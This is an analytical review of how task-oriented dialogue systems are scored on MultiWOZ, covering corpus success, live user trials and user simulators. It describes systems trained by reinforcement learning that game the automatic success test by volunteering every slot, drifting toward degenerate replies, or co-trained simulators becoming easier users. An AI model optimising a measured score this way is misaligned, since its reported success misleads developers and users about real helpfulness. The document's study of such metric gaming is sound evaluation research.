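No experiment in the study tested greedy behaviour on its own. Tuning rewarded any change that made success more likely, including answering a request that the system would otherwise have missed, so some of the gain may have come from the system becoming more reliable. A cleaner test would compare two versions of one system that differ only in whether they wait for the user to ask, both on the recordings and with live users.

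### The corpus results in the thesis

Wen repeated the corpus experiment for his thesis and got quite different results. For each model he tried 60 combinations of learning rate, regularisation (a setting that limits overfitting) and random seed, and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

| Intentions | Gain from tuning, 2017 paper | Untuned, thesis | Tuned, thesis | Gain from tuning, thesis |
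|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +15.5 | 78.7% | 77.2% | −1.5 |
| 70 | +20.6 | 80.9% | 83.8% | +2.9 |
| 100 | +21.4 | 69.1% | 81.6% | +12.5 |

The tuned systems score about as well as before, but the untuned ones score much better. With 70 intentions, untuned LIDM scores higher than the best NDM in the thesis, which reaches 80.1%. A patient policy learnt from the clerks can apparently score well on recorded dialogues, at least on this small restaurant corpus. The large deficit in the paper may be due as much to an unlucky or poorly configured training run as to the score's bias.

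Tuning also raised BLEU in all three cases, by 0.013 to 0.024, so the replies came closer to the clerks' own. If the system had only learnt to volunteer more than the clerks did, BLEU would probably have fallen. BLEU may have risen because it is part of the reward, but the rise is another sign that tuning changed more than when the system gave information.

In the thesis, Wen still describes untuned LIDM as weak on the recordings and explains the discrepancy in the same way, but also attributes the tuned system's greedy behaviour to the fixed user and the sparse reward for success, which gives the system little guidance on individual turns. The live results are the same as in the paper, so Wen evidently did not run a new trial. If the judges talked to the systems from the original experiment, the paper's corpus scores are the right comparison for their ratings, and the discrepancy remains.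 The thesis results show that the discrepancy may not recur even in another training run of the same model.

*Deep Generative Models for Natural Language Processing* (Miao, 2017), the doctoral thesis of the paper's other lead author, reprints the original results and explanation but adds no new trial. Other researchers can repeat the corpus half of the experiment because CamRest676 is public and Wen released *NNDial*, an open-source toolkit for building these systems. They would have to recruit new judges to repeat the half that used human judges.

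*Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* (2021) independently describes similar behaviour in a system that, to avoid losing reward, sometimes gives users more information than they need. The paper calls this behaviour "cautious" and uses "greedy" for a system that books a taxi before it knows the destination. It attributes both behaviours to gaps in the automatic metrics, but its evidence, too, consists of example conversations.

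### Did people object to the greedy system?

The judges in the 2017 trial gave the greedy system, tuned LIDM, the highest success rating. It also had the shortest conversations, and its comprehension and naturalness scores were practically the same as those of untuned LIDM. The trial therefore does not support the claim that humans reject the success of greedy systems. The judges disagreed with the corpus score about the patient system, which they found about as successful as the others.

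With 200 conversations per system, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a dislike of greedy replies strong enough to lower human-rated success from 92% to 83%. It could have missed a milder dislike, especially since the published ratings do not include a question about unrequested information.

*What Does The User Want?* (2021) shows how users in a trial can rate a particular behaviour. It compares two policies, each trained on only 200 dialogues, in 400 live conversations per policy. The better policy succeeded 71% of the time, which left room for differences in either direction. Users also rated whether the system asked for information when necessary. They rated the better policy much higher on this question, and their answers correlated with their overall ratings. The question doesn't cover information the system volunteers, but a similar one about unnecessary details would have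 tested the greedy policy more directly than a question about success.

Live users can even report more success with a system that shows them far more than they need. *Dialogue Management for Interactive API Search* (2021) describes a human study of systems that help programmers find a software function. One policy asked clarifying questions and recommended single functions, while the other showed a new list at every turn. The list policy could display up to 150 functions over 25 turns, which the paper likens to a brute-force search. It succeeded in 75% of cases, against 58% for the policy that asked questions, but it scored lower (−16.69 against −12.01) on a reward that also accounted for the burden of the conversation.

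## What happens when systems are trained to raise the score?

In the 2017 experiment, a reply could earn up to half a point for resembling the clerk's, so success was only part of the reward. Two years later, researchers began to train systems on corpus success alone. One of these systems, LAVA, outscored the human clerks on the MultiWOZ test set, but live users reported success in only 63% of their conversations with it. Users of another system, AuGPT, reported success in 91% of their conversations, although it scored almost 28 points lower than LAVA on the recordings. These results are strong evidence against using corpus success to compare different kinds of system. They are much weaker evidence about greedy behaviour, because the systems differed in many other ways.

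### Turning the test into a training exercise

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, wanted to apply reinforcement learning to MultiWOZ, for which no user simulator existed yet. They first trained a system to imitate the recorded clerks and then used the corpus test itself for further training:

1. Draw a dialogue at random from the training set.
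2. Generate a reply at every system turn, but leave the recorded context unchanged.
3. Compute the success rate from the generated replies.
4. Use the result as the reward and adjust the policy.

Their system, LaRL (short for Latent Action Reinforcement Learning), resembles LIDM in that it chooses a hidden code before it writes a reply. Where LIDM has up to 100 intentions, LaRL can combine several variables into one code. Ten variables with 20 values each, for example, allow about ten trillion combinations. If c_t is the context at turn t, z_t the code and R_t the reward credited to that turn, training changes the policy in the direction

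∇J = E[Σ_t R_t ∇ log p(z_t | c_t)].

Training makes the codes that the system chose in successful dialogues more likely. It doesn't change the part of the system that turns codes into sentences. Zhao and colleagues separated choosing codes from producing sentences because earlier systems that treated every word as an action had drifted into incomprehensible language.

Zhao and colleagues compare this set-up to a contextual bandit, a problem in which a program sees a situation, makes a choice and collects a reward, but the choice doesn't affect the next situation. As in any replay, the system therefore can't get an answer by asking the user a question.

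Training also rewards repetition, because the system is given the clerk's earlier replies instead of its own. Suppose the goal requires the address and the policy mentions it with probability q at each of k turns. As in the toy calculation, the address then appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. This probability increases with q, with slope k(1 − q)^(k−1). With three turns, the slope is 1.92 at q = 0.2 but only 0.12 at q = 0.8, where the address already appears in 99% of dialogues. Training thus pushes the policy towards mentioning the address at every turn, but the push weakens long before the policy is completely greedy.

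Zhao and colleagues knew that a system can earn a high reward without producing human language. They proposed plotting the best reward within each limit on perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the recorded replies. A greedy policy would also have a higher perplexity, because it would be bad at predicting the clerks' questions, but the plot can't distinguish it from a policy that writes gibberish.

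### LAVA and the human score

In *LAVA*, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2020) kept this reward but changed how the system learns its codes. They also trained the model to compress and reconstruct the clerks' replies, so that similar codes would stand for similar replies. The table shows their results before and after reinforcement learning, scored with the original MultiWOZ script.

| System | Success before | Success after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
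|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word model | 52.3% | 75.2% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| LaRL, reproduced | 57.3% | 78.2% | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| LAVA, best version | 58.0% | 83.4% | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Success rose by 21 to 25 points while the replies became less like the clerks'. LAVA's Inform rate also rose, from 72.0% to 85.6%. Among the dialogues in which LAVA made a suitable offer, the share in which it also mentioned every required slot rose from 81% to 97%. Either volunteering more information or answering more of the users' questions would raise this share.

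LAVA's best-known score, 94.8%, comes from evaluating the same model with a modified script. The original script checked for a train's ID even if the user had not asked for it. The modified script dropped this requirement, which alone added 11.4 points.

Lubis and colleagues compared LAVA's 94.8% with 82.3% for the human clerks. They say they recalculated LAVA's score with the new script, but don't mention recalculating the clerks' score. If the human figure came from the original script, LAVA's lead was about one point when both were scored with that script, instead of 12.5. They also warned that the test only estimates how a dialogue would unfold, and called for an evaluation with real users.

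### A hand-written rule for volunteering

Jeon and Lee (2021), in *DORA*, added a rule after training with the stated purpose of improving the success rate. Whenever their system gives any information about a hotel, restaurant or attraction, it must also give the phone number, address and postcode. They could add this rule because the system chooses labelled actions, such as giving a hotel's name, before it writes a sentence.

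This comes close to the missing experiment from 2017, in which two versions of one system differ only in how much information they volunteer. Jeon and Lee ran the corpus half of that experiment ten times, with five versions of the reward on two editions of MultiWOZ. The rule changed success by between −0.1 and +1.9 points. They used only automatic scores, so their results don't show what live users would think of the extra details.

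The effect was small partly because there was little left to gain. Volunteering requested slots can't fix an unsuitable offer, so the rule couldn't raise the success rate above the Inform rate. With success as the only reward, DORA had an Inform rate of 94.9%, and the rule raised its success rate from 90.0% to 91.9%. Adding the rule to the version before reinforcement learning would have been a better test. That version had a success rate of 74.6% and an Inform rate of 85.6%, so the rule could have produced at most 11 of the 15.4 points that reinforcement learning added.

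Jeon and Lee also tried to discourage unnecessary actions. In one version, they added a reward for precision P, the share of the system's actions that the recorded clerk also took. In another, they subtracted from P the share that the clerk did not take, which gives P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1. On MultiWOZ 2.0, success was 92.0% with the first reward and 88.9% with the second. They suggest that the penalty fell on some appropriate actions that were missing from the recording.

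The published training procedure subtracts the average from each of these rewards and divides by the standard deviation, which makes P and 2P − 1 identical. The 3.1-point difference must therefore come from chance or from some other setting. It isn't evidence about whether a penalty for unrequested information lowers success, but it suggests that two training runs can differ by a few points even when their rewards are equivalent.

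### Thirteen systems under one script

Published scores are even harder to compare because each group adapted the test. Nekvinda and Dušek re-scored 13 systems twice, once with a common script and once with a lenient one that combined several generous choices from existing scripts. They also counted the distinct three-word sequences (trigrams) in the replies, treating placeholders as words.

| System | Correct dialogue state supplied | Published success | Common script | Lenient script | Distinct trigrams |
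|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | no | 60.4% | 47.6% | 63.0% | 1,755 |
| MinTL | no | 72.7% | 65.4% | 71.1% | 2,525 |
| UBAR | no | 81.8% | 70.3% | 75.0% | 5,238 |
| SOLOIST | no | 72.9% | 72.4% | 76.2% | 7,923 |
| AuGPT | no | 72.9% | 60.5% | 62.4% | 5,843 |
| LABES | no | 67.1% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 3,228 |
| DoTS | no | 74.2% | 68.7% | 74.4% | 5,162 |
| MarCo | yes | 77.8% | 87.2% | 89.9% | 3,002 |
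| HDSA | yes | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.2% | 2,019 |
| HDNO | yes | 83.0% | 83.4% | 90.2% | 315 |
| SFN | yes | 72.1% | 82.3% | 87.0% | 1,218 |
| UniConv | yes | 76.3% | 58.7% | 60.1% | 2,932 |
| LAVA | yes | 94.8% | 93.5% | 95.9% | 708 |
| Human replies | yes | | 90.9% | 96.6% | 25,212 |

The re-scored figures for LABES cover only 92% of the test replies. UniConv is seven points ahead of HDSA in the published scores but almost 21 points behind when scored with the common script.

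An important choice in scoring is how to compare the venues a system offers with those that fit the user's goal. MarCo's and HDSA's scripts require every offered venue to fit, LAVA's checks one drawn at random, and DAMD's accepts any overlap between the two lists. The lenient script also accepts any overlap, and it raises DAMD's success from 47.6% to 63.0%. Nekvinda and Dušek conclude that the generous rules had hidden DAMD's trouble in tracking what the user wanted.

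The ranking of LAVA and the clerks also depends on the script. LAVA leads by 2.6 points with the common script but trails by 0.7 with the lenient one. With 1,000 test dialogues, even the larger difference is barely outside the margin of error.

The clerks' score of 90.9% is also 8.6 points higher than the 82.3% in the papers by Lubis and colleagues, although both figures are for the same test set. Only 3.3 points of this gap are in the Inform rate. When the offer was suitable, the clerks passed the second part of the test 97% of the time with Nekvinda and Dušek's script and 91% of the time in the other evaluation. The most likely cause is that the scripts recognise information in a reply differently. MultiWOZ's original delexicalisation misses some values and leaves them as ordinary text, so the script may have failed to count a postcode that a clerk gave. Nekvinda and Dušek converted the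 placeholders to a common set of 18, and their database search tolerated differences in spelling. Neither group broke the gap down by cause, but it comes from the measurement, since the clerks' replies were the same.

SFN, HDNO and LAVA, the three systems that used reinforcement learning, have the fewest distinct trigrams. HDNO uses 315, about 1% of the number in the clerks' replies, and LAVA uses 708, about 3%. A system that answers most questions with the same list of contact details would have a low count, but so would one that always asks the same question, so the count alone doesn't prove that a system is greedy.

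The printed replies are just as mixed. When asked about the botanic gardens, all three systems trained with reinforcement learning give a phone number, but so do two of the other ten. When asked for an expensive restaurant, only LAVA gives contact details. HDNO suggests a restaurant and offers to book it, and SFN asks about the cuisine. A system trained on success can evidently keep some patient behaviour. LAVA's replies are also slightly shorter than the clerks', averaging 13.3 words against 14.1.

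### The 2022 trial with live users

In 2022, Lubis and colleagues ran the user trial they had called for two years earlier. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk received randomly generated goals, held typed conversations with one of four systems, then reported whether they had reached their goals and rated the system from 1 to 5. Each system took part in 400 conversations.

Besides LAVA, the trial included HDSA, which learns from labelled system actions, and AuGPT, a version of the language model GPT-2 adapted to dialogue. The fourth system, LAVA+PLAS, has a similar design to LAVA but learnt from a different estimate of success.

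| System | Corpus success | Human-rated success | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA | 94.8% ± 1.5 | 63.25% ± 4.7 | 3.44 |
| HDSA | 74.5% ± 2.7 | 55.25% ± 4.9 | 3.09 |
| LAVA+PLAS | 73.4% ± 2.7 | 63.0% ± 4.8 | 3.34 |
| AuGPT | 67.2% ± 2.9 | 90.75% ± 2.9 | 4.34 |
| Human clerks | 82.3% ± 2.4 | not tested | not tested |

The comparison between LAVA and LAVA+PLAS is the most useful because the two systems share much of their design and used the same supporting components in the live trial. LAVA led by 21.4 points on the recordings. With live users, LAVA succeeded in 253 conversations and LAVA+PLAS in 252. The margin of error on the live difference is just under 7 points, so the trial rules out a lead close to the one on the recordings. Lubis and colleagues note that each system did much better on the measure used as its own reward.

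Training on corpus success may still have helped live users. The trial didn't include a version of LAVA from before reinforcement learning, so we don't know how many users that version would have satisfied. Both forms of training may have improved on it by a similar amount.

LAVA's lead over HDSA partly carried over to live users. It was 20.3 points on the recordings and 8 points, give or take about 7, in the live trial. The trial therefore doesn't show that corpus success is unrelated to what users experience.

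### Why AuGPT came last on one test and first on the other

On the recordings, AuGPT had to work out the user's constraints, while the other systems received the correct dialogue state with every turn. In the live trial, the other systems needed a separate program, a state tracker, to work out the constraints. The tracker they used gets every constraint right on only 52% of turns in the MultiWOZ test set. If it misses the price range, even a good policy may recommend the wrong restaurant.

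AuGPT also had a large advantage in training, because GPT-2 had already learnt from a huge collection of general text and AuGPT's developers trained it further on two dialogue datasets besides MultiWOZ. Lubis and colleagues judged from the conversations that AuGPT understood users and wrote replies better than the other systems, which they attribute to its training on orders of magnitude more data.

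Another experiment shows how much a tracker can affect success. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) recruited 100 workers to talk to each of five systems. Two systems had the same hand-written policy and method of producing sentences, but different components for understanding the user. One succeeded 62% of the time and the other 27%, a 35-point gap that is larger than the one between AuGPT and LAVA.

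The weaker component in that experiment made mistakes about constraints and also failed to pass on what the user was trying to do, such as confirming the time of a booking. The loss in the 2022 trial may therefore have been smaller. Still, a poor tracker could explain much of AuGPT's advantage even if the systems were equally greedy.

### How much does the correlation of −0.46 tell us?

Lubis and colleagues report a correlation of −0.460 between corpus success and human-rated success. They call it a moderate inverse correlation and attribute it to context mismatch. Their table labels the statistic Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far raters agree when they sort things into categories. But the value is the ordinary Pearson correlation across the four systems:

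r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x is a system's corpus success and y its human-rated success. The averages, x̄ and ȳ, are 77.5 and 68.1.

| System | x − x̄ | y − ȳ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | −10.3 | +22.7 | −233.1 |
| LAVA | +17.3 | −4.8 | −83.4 |
| LAVA+PLAS | −4.1 | −5.1 | +20.6 |
| HDSA | −3.0 | −12.8 | +38.1 |

The products add up to −257.7, and the squared differences to 431.2 for x and 727.7 for y. The correlation is therefore −257.7 / √(431.2 × 727.7) = −0.46.

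Most of the negative total comes from AuGPT. Without it, the averages become 80.9 and 60.5, the products add up to +53.1, and the squared differences add up to 290.4 and 41.4. The correlation is then 53.1 / √(290.4 × 41.4) = +0.48.

Neither correlation is reliable. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, four pairs of measurements are equally likely to give any correlation between −1 and +1, so a result at least as far from zero as −0.46 would occur 54% of the time. With only three systems, a result at least as far from zero as +0.48 is even more likely.

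Leaving out LAVA instead of AuGPT gives a correlation of −0.998 among the remaining three systems. LAVA's printed replies are the greediest, and Lubis and colleagues chose it to illustrate context mismatch, so removing it should have weakened the inverse correlation if greed or mismatch had caused it. Three systems can't establish a relationship, but the pattern fits the differences in training and state tracking better than an explanation based on LAVA's behaviour.

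### What users made of the greedy system

The 2022 trial gives no evidence that users disliked unrequested information. LAVA's average rating was slightly higher than LAVA+PLAS's and clearly higher than HDSA's. As in the 2017 trial, however, users didn't rate whether the systems gave too much information, and Lubis and colleagues didn't count how often each system gave information that users hadn't requested.

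The live trial by Takanobu and colleagues also included DAMD and two versions of LaRL with different state trackers. They list corpus success rates of 79.2% for LaRL and 60.4% for DAMD. With live users, DAMD and the better version of LaRL each succeeded 23% of the time, and the other version of LaRL succeeded 14% of the time. Only 100 people judged each system, so the better version of LaRL could have been up to 12 points ahead of or behind DAMD, but a 19-point lead like the one on the corpus is unlikely. This corpus comparison was also uneven, because LaRL received the correct dialogue state and DAMD did not.

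Workers rated the appropriateness of LaRL's replies 2.4 to 2.5 out of 5, and DAMD's 2.65. They could have rated LaRL lower because unrequested details irritated them. Misunderstandings could also have lowered its rating, since workers rated LaRL below DAMD for understanding what they said.

Takanobu and colleagues measured precision, but only in conversations with a simulated user. About 40% of the information LaRL gave had been requested by the user, compared with 47% for HDSA, which had the same component for understanding the user but no reinforcement learning. LaRL also gave more of what the user asked for, 68% against 62%. One would expect this pattern if training on corpus success had made LaRL greedier, but a third system, MDRG, had a precision of only 35% without any such training. A system can give unrequested information because it has learnt to volunteer it or because it has misunderstood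 the question.

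## Does a simulated user give a truer score?

A program that plays the user can answer the system's questions, so a system that asks them no longer fails just because a recorded user has moved on. On MultiWOZ, replacing the recorded users with a simulator raised three systems' success rates by 6 to 9 points. In the 2022 trial, a simulator ranked four systems almost exactly as people did. But simulated dialogues are usually scored with the same success test as recorded ones, and that test doesn't penalise unrequested information. Simulators also tend to be more cooperative than people. In both trials with task-oriented systems, simulated and human-rated success differed by more than 20 points for some systems.

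### How a simulator works

A simulator starts from a goal like the ones the MultiWOZ workers received. After each reply, it updates what it still has to say or ask and writes its next message accordingly. It stops when nothing is left or the conversation reaches a length limit.

Agenda-based simulators imitate a user with hand-written rules. ConvLab, an open-source toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, includes one that Takanobu and colleagues used in their experiments. One component turns the system's sentence into dialogue acts, which are labels such as "gives the address" or "asks for the area". A set of rules keeps what the simulator still has to say or ask in a stack and determines what it brings up next. A third component searches the corpus for a suitable sentence.

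Suppose the goal is again to find a cheap Italian restaurant and get its address and phone number. If a patient system asks about the area, the rules put an answer on top of the stack, and the simulated user says any area will do. Once the system names a restaurant, the user asks for the address and phone number. If a greedy system gives the restaurant's name, address and phone number in its first reply, the rules remove both requests from the stack and the user says goodbye. Both systems succeed, but the greedy one has the shorter conversation. If it also gives the postcode, the stack doesn't change, because it never contained a request for the postcode.

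Learned simulators replace some or all of the rules with a model trained on recorded users. Cheng and colleagues built theirs from T5, a language model that converts one text into another. It takes the unfinished part of the goal and the conversation so far, and produces the user's next dialogue acts and message. After each exchange, the program deletes from the goal whatever the user or the system has dealt with. The conversation ends when the goal is empty, the conversation gets too long, or either side says thank you or goodbye.

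The newest type is a large language model (LLM) given the goal as a written instruction, along with advice on how to behave. It needs no hand-written rules or recorded dialogues for a new task. But the model itself has to keep track of what it has already covered, so it can leave out part of the goal or end the conversation too soon.

### From recorded users to simulated ones

Cheng and colleagues tested three systems on MultiWOZ with recorded users and again with their simulator. They computed the Inform and success rates the same way both times.

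| System | Inform, recorded | Inform, simulated | Success, recorded | Success, simulated | Coherence, recorded | Coherence, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 91.9% | 95.1% | 82.8% | 92.0% | 82.7 | 97.0 |
| PPTOD | 92.0% | 91.5% | 79.9% | 86.2% | 82.8 | 95.9 |
| MTTOD | 94.3% | 94.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% | 83.7 | 97.1 |

Success rose for all three systems, but Inform rose only for UBAR, so most of the gain came from requested slots. Among dialogues in which the system made a suitable offer, the share in which it also mentioned every requested slot rose from 91% to 97% for MTTOD, from 87% to 94% for PPTOD, and from 90% to 97% for UBAR. We would expect this if replay had lacked turns the systems needed, since a simulated user who still needs the phone number can ask for it.

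The ranking also changed. MTTOD scored 2.6 points higher than UBAR with recorded users and one point lower with simulated ones. Neither difference is larger than the margin of error for 1,000 dialogues per system, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the systems are too close to separate. PPTOD came last both times.

To measure coherence, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish neighbouring turns in real dialogues from randomly paired ones, and averaged its confidence over each conversation. Their taxi conversation, in which the recorded user answers a question about the pickup place with an arrival time, scores 57.2, while a taxi booking between two people scores 98.0. The simulator's higher coherence scores in the table are good evidence that it removes most of the mismatches. Its conversations also score higher than the recorded human dialogues, which average 93.1, but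 that doesn't show they are better than real ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the human dialogues are more varied than the classifier can handle.

The simulator may also have made the task easier. It was trained on the same corpus as the systems, and models trained this way tend to produce common phrasings, which the systems should find easier to process. In the Indian restaurant example, the recorded user mentions the price only when the clerk asks about it, while the simulated user asks for an expensive restaurant straight away. The gains of 6 to 9 points therefore reflect both a user who can react and one who is easier to serve. Because no people talked to the three systems, we can't tell how much each effect contributed.

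### Training a system on its simulated user

Cheng and colleagues then trained MTTOD and the simulator together. Both received a reward of 1 when a conversation succeeded and 0 otherwise. The researchers alternated between the two, updating one for 200 conversations while keeping the other fixed. In further experiments, they added a small reward for fluency or coherence. They measured fluency by how well a language model trained on MultiWOZ could predict each reply, with lower scores for more predictable replies. This table averages the five training runs they list for each reward.

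| Reward | Success | Fluency score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 91.0% | 0.79 | 97.1 |
| Success | 97.1% | 0.87 | 93.8 |
| Success and fluency | 90.8% | 0.83 | 93.9 |
| Success and coherence | 88.8% | 0.85 | 93.5 |
| Recorded human dialogues | | 1.44 | 93.1 |

Training on success raised the success rate by 6 points but made the replies less fluent and the conversations less coherent. The additional rewards hardly helped. Some runs did well, but others ended with success rates of 80% or 84%, and on average both versions did slightly worse than the system without reinforcement learning.

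The fluency score measures quality poorly. The reply "Cote is cb21uf", which came from this kind of training, scores 1.49, almost the same as the average human reply, because garbled sentences and original ones are equally hard for the language model to predict.

Another problem with joint training is that the simulator also learns. It can raise the success rate by becoming an easier user, for example by phrasing its requests in the form the system handles best. Cheng and colleagues report the trained system's results only with the simulator trained alongside it. The 97.1% shows that the two programs work well together, but people may phrase their requests differently.

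Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether such gains carry over to people. They trained copies of the same small language model to be general assistants, changing only the simulator each copy practised with. One simulator was an LLM instructed to act like a user. Another was the same LLM, further trained on messages real people had written to chatbots. Other language models judged the conversations and provided the reward.

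The assistant that practised with the role-playing simulator earned higher rewards in simulation. But when 283 people compared assistants, they preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points), which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant that had practised with the simulator trained on human messages 58.1% of the time (±3.8 points). These were open-ended conversations without a fixed list of slots, so they did not test greedy policies in particular. The result does show that a system can improve with one kind of simulated user without improving for people.

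Suh and colleagues also suggest an easier check: testing a system on simulators it did not train with. Assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the simulator trained on human messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator also did well with the role-playing ones. The same check on the jointly trained MTTOD would show how much of its 97.1% score depends on the simulator it trained with.

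### Agreement with people in the 2022 trial

Lubis and colleagues also tested the four systems from their user trial on simulated users, running 1,000 conversations per system. They used the agenda-based simulator from ConvLab-2, a later version of ConvLab.

| System | Corpus success | Simulated success | Human-rated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 67.2% | 83.3% | 90.75% |
| LAVA+PLAS | 73.4% | 45.3% | 63.0% |
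| LAVA | 94.8% | 40.0% | 63.25% |
| HDSA | 74.5% | 25.9% | 55.25% |

Simulated success has a correlation of 0.99 with human-rated success, compared with −0.46 for corpus success. The simulated-success correlation also depends much less on AuGPT and is still 0.96 without that system. If simulated and human-rated success were unrelated, four systems would give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.99 about 1% of the time, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.96 is weaker evidence because, with only three systems, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong nearly a fifth of the time.

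The simulator's advantage over replay comes partly from its ability to react and partly from testing the complete systems, as the human users did. That included the imperfect state tracker, which LAVA, LAVA+PLAS and HDSA didn't need in replay. Some of the simulator's agreement with people would therefore probably remain even if it reacted badly.

Comparing LAVA with LAVA+PLAS is fairer, because both had the same help in each test. On this pair, the simulator result was much closer to the human result than the replay result was. LAVA scored 21 points higher than LAVA+PLAS on replay and 5 points lower with the simulator, with a margin of error of about 4 on the simulator result. People rated the two equally successful.

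One reason may be that volunteering information is riskier in a real conversation. Lubis and colleagues had to replace the systems' placeholders with actual names and numbers before a user could read the replies. If the database search returned nothing, or the system was talking about the wrong domain, the user saw "I'm sorry, could you say that again?" instead of the reply. A phone placeholder that always earns credit in replay could therefore waste a turn in the simulated and human conversations.

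The simulator was less accurate at estimating how often the systems succeed. Its success rates were 7 to 29 points lower than the human ones (23 points lower for LAVA). The two rates measure slightly different things. A simulated conversation counted as successful only if the system provided all the requested information and made the required bookings. HDSA completed only 7% of its bookings in simulation, yet 55% of its human users reported reaching their goal. Some of them may not have needed a booking, and others may not have noticed that the system hadn't made one.

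### Where a simulator and people disagreed

The earlier trial by Takanobu and colleagues used a similar simulator but produced errors in the opposite direction. They tested 16 systems in simulation, then chose five and tested each with 100 people.

| System | Simulated success | Human-rated success |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written policy, BERT for understanding the user | 80.9% | 62% |
| DAMD | 48.5% | 23% |
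| LaRL, BERT for understanding the user | 47.7% | 23% |
| LaRL, SUMBT state tracker | 40.4% | 14% |
| Hand-written policy, SUMBT state tracker | 27.8% | 27% |

In this trial, the simulated rates were too high for every system, by up to 26 points. Takanobu and colleagues partly blame the corpus, which provided the language for both the simulator and the systems. Human users phrased things in less familiar ways and did things the simulator did not, such as checking whether the system had really booked seven seats. Apparently, you can't convert a simulated success rate into a human one by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

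The correlation between the two rates across the five systems is 0.84, mostly because the best system scored far above the others with both the simulator and people. Among the remaining four, the correlation is −0.30, so the simulator was no help in ranking them. Takanobu and colleagues also report correlations within each system, presumably across user goals, ranging from 0.46 to 0.72. They conclude that simulation is a reasonable substitute for human trials early in development. The results support this for finding large differences, such as the one between the best system and the rest.

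The two systems with the SUMBT tracker are especially relevant to greedy policies. One used a hand-written policy and the other used LaRL, which learnt from corpus success. The simulator put LaRL nearly 13 points ahead, but people put it 13 points behind, give or take 11. In the simulated conversations, LaRL supplied 64% of the requested information, compared with 44% for the hand-written policy. But only 36% of the information it gave had been requested, compared with 51% for the hand-written policy. The simulator's success test ignores precision, so it rewarded LaRL's higher recall without penalising the unrequested information.

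This is the clearest case in which a simulator favoured the less selective system and people did not, but it doesn't prove that the extra information bothered anyone. Either of two other differences could explain the result. The hand-written policy used sentences from the corpus while LaRL generated its own, and people rated LaRL lower on how well it understood them (2.17 out of 5, against 2.85).

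### Language models in the role of the user

Since 2025, several studies have compared LLM simulators with people on the same tasks. The two most detailed use customer-service conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark for LLM agents that can look up and change orders or flight bookings.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 participants in most groups. They used GPT-4o as the agent throughout. To select the tasks, they ran each one five times with a simulated user and took three from each level of success, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. The agent's success rate on the selected tasks was therefore 50% with the simulated user, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

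The overall rates are close, but the errors on individual levels are larger. Seshadri and colleagues averaged the absolute difference between human and simulated success over the levels:

error = Σ_i w_i |h_i − s_i|,

where h_i and s_i are the human and simulated success rates at level i, and w_i is that level's share of the human conversations. The result for American participants was 15.1 points. On tasks where the simulated user always failed, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded in three runs out of five, they succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

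Some of this error comes from how the tasks were selected. A task with a true success rate of 10% has a 59% chance of failing all five runs, so tasks that scored zero would tend to score higher when rerun, even with the same simulator. Five runs are too few to separate this effect from a real difference between simulated and human users.

The success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The participants' backgrounds had an effect of similar size. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so a single simulated user can't represent both.

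In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with 451 people, 31 simulators and 165 tasks. Their agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. They call these simulators an "easy mode" because simulated users give more details up front and are less likely to object when something goes wrong.

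In one example, a person and a simulator each want to return an air purifier. When asked for a name, postcode and order number, the person types only the name and postcode, while the simulator replies in full sentences and explains that it doesn't remember the order number. The simulator finishes in three turns and the person in eight. Across all conversations, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

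People may also do worse because they are acting out a task that isn't their own. They are more likely to forget part of it than a customer with a real problem, and a failure caused by forgetting is poor evidence about the agent. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people but only 40% of those with simulators. Zhou and colleagues used an LLM to remove conversations in which participants hadn't played their role properly, which may have raised their human success rate.

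A simulator can be harder for assistants without being more realistic. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced the simulator UserLM-8b, reports that assistants performed about 17% worse with it than with GPT-based simulators. The paper attributes UserLM-8b's more varied behaviour to training on real users' messages. But in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8b resembled people less than most general-purpose models did. It sometimes wrote as if it were the customer-service agent, and its messages contained almost twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers as people's. Zhou and colleagues think agents did worse with it because it followed its instructions badly.

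Neither τ-bench study had people test several agents, so the studies show how far a simulator can misjudge one agent's success rate, but not whether it would rank two agents in the wrong order. If an easy simulated user helps every agent equally, the ranking stays the same. A comparison between a patient and a greedy agent is less reliable, because an easy user may help one more than the other.

### Do simulated users mind unrequested information?

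None of these studies varied how much information the system volunteered. Zhou and colleagues came closest. In a survey, they asked people whether the agent had asked too many or too few questions and how much effort it took to answer them, but not whether the agent had told them things they didn't need.

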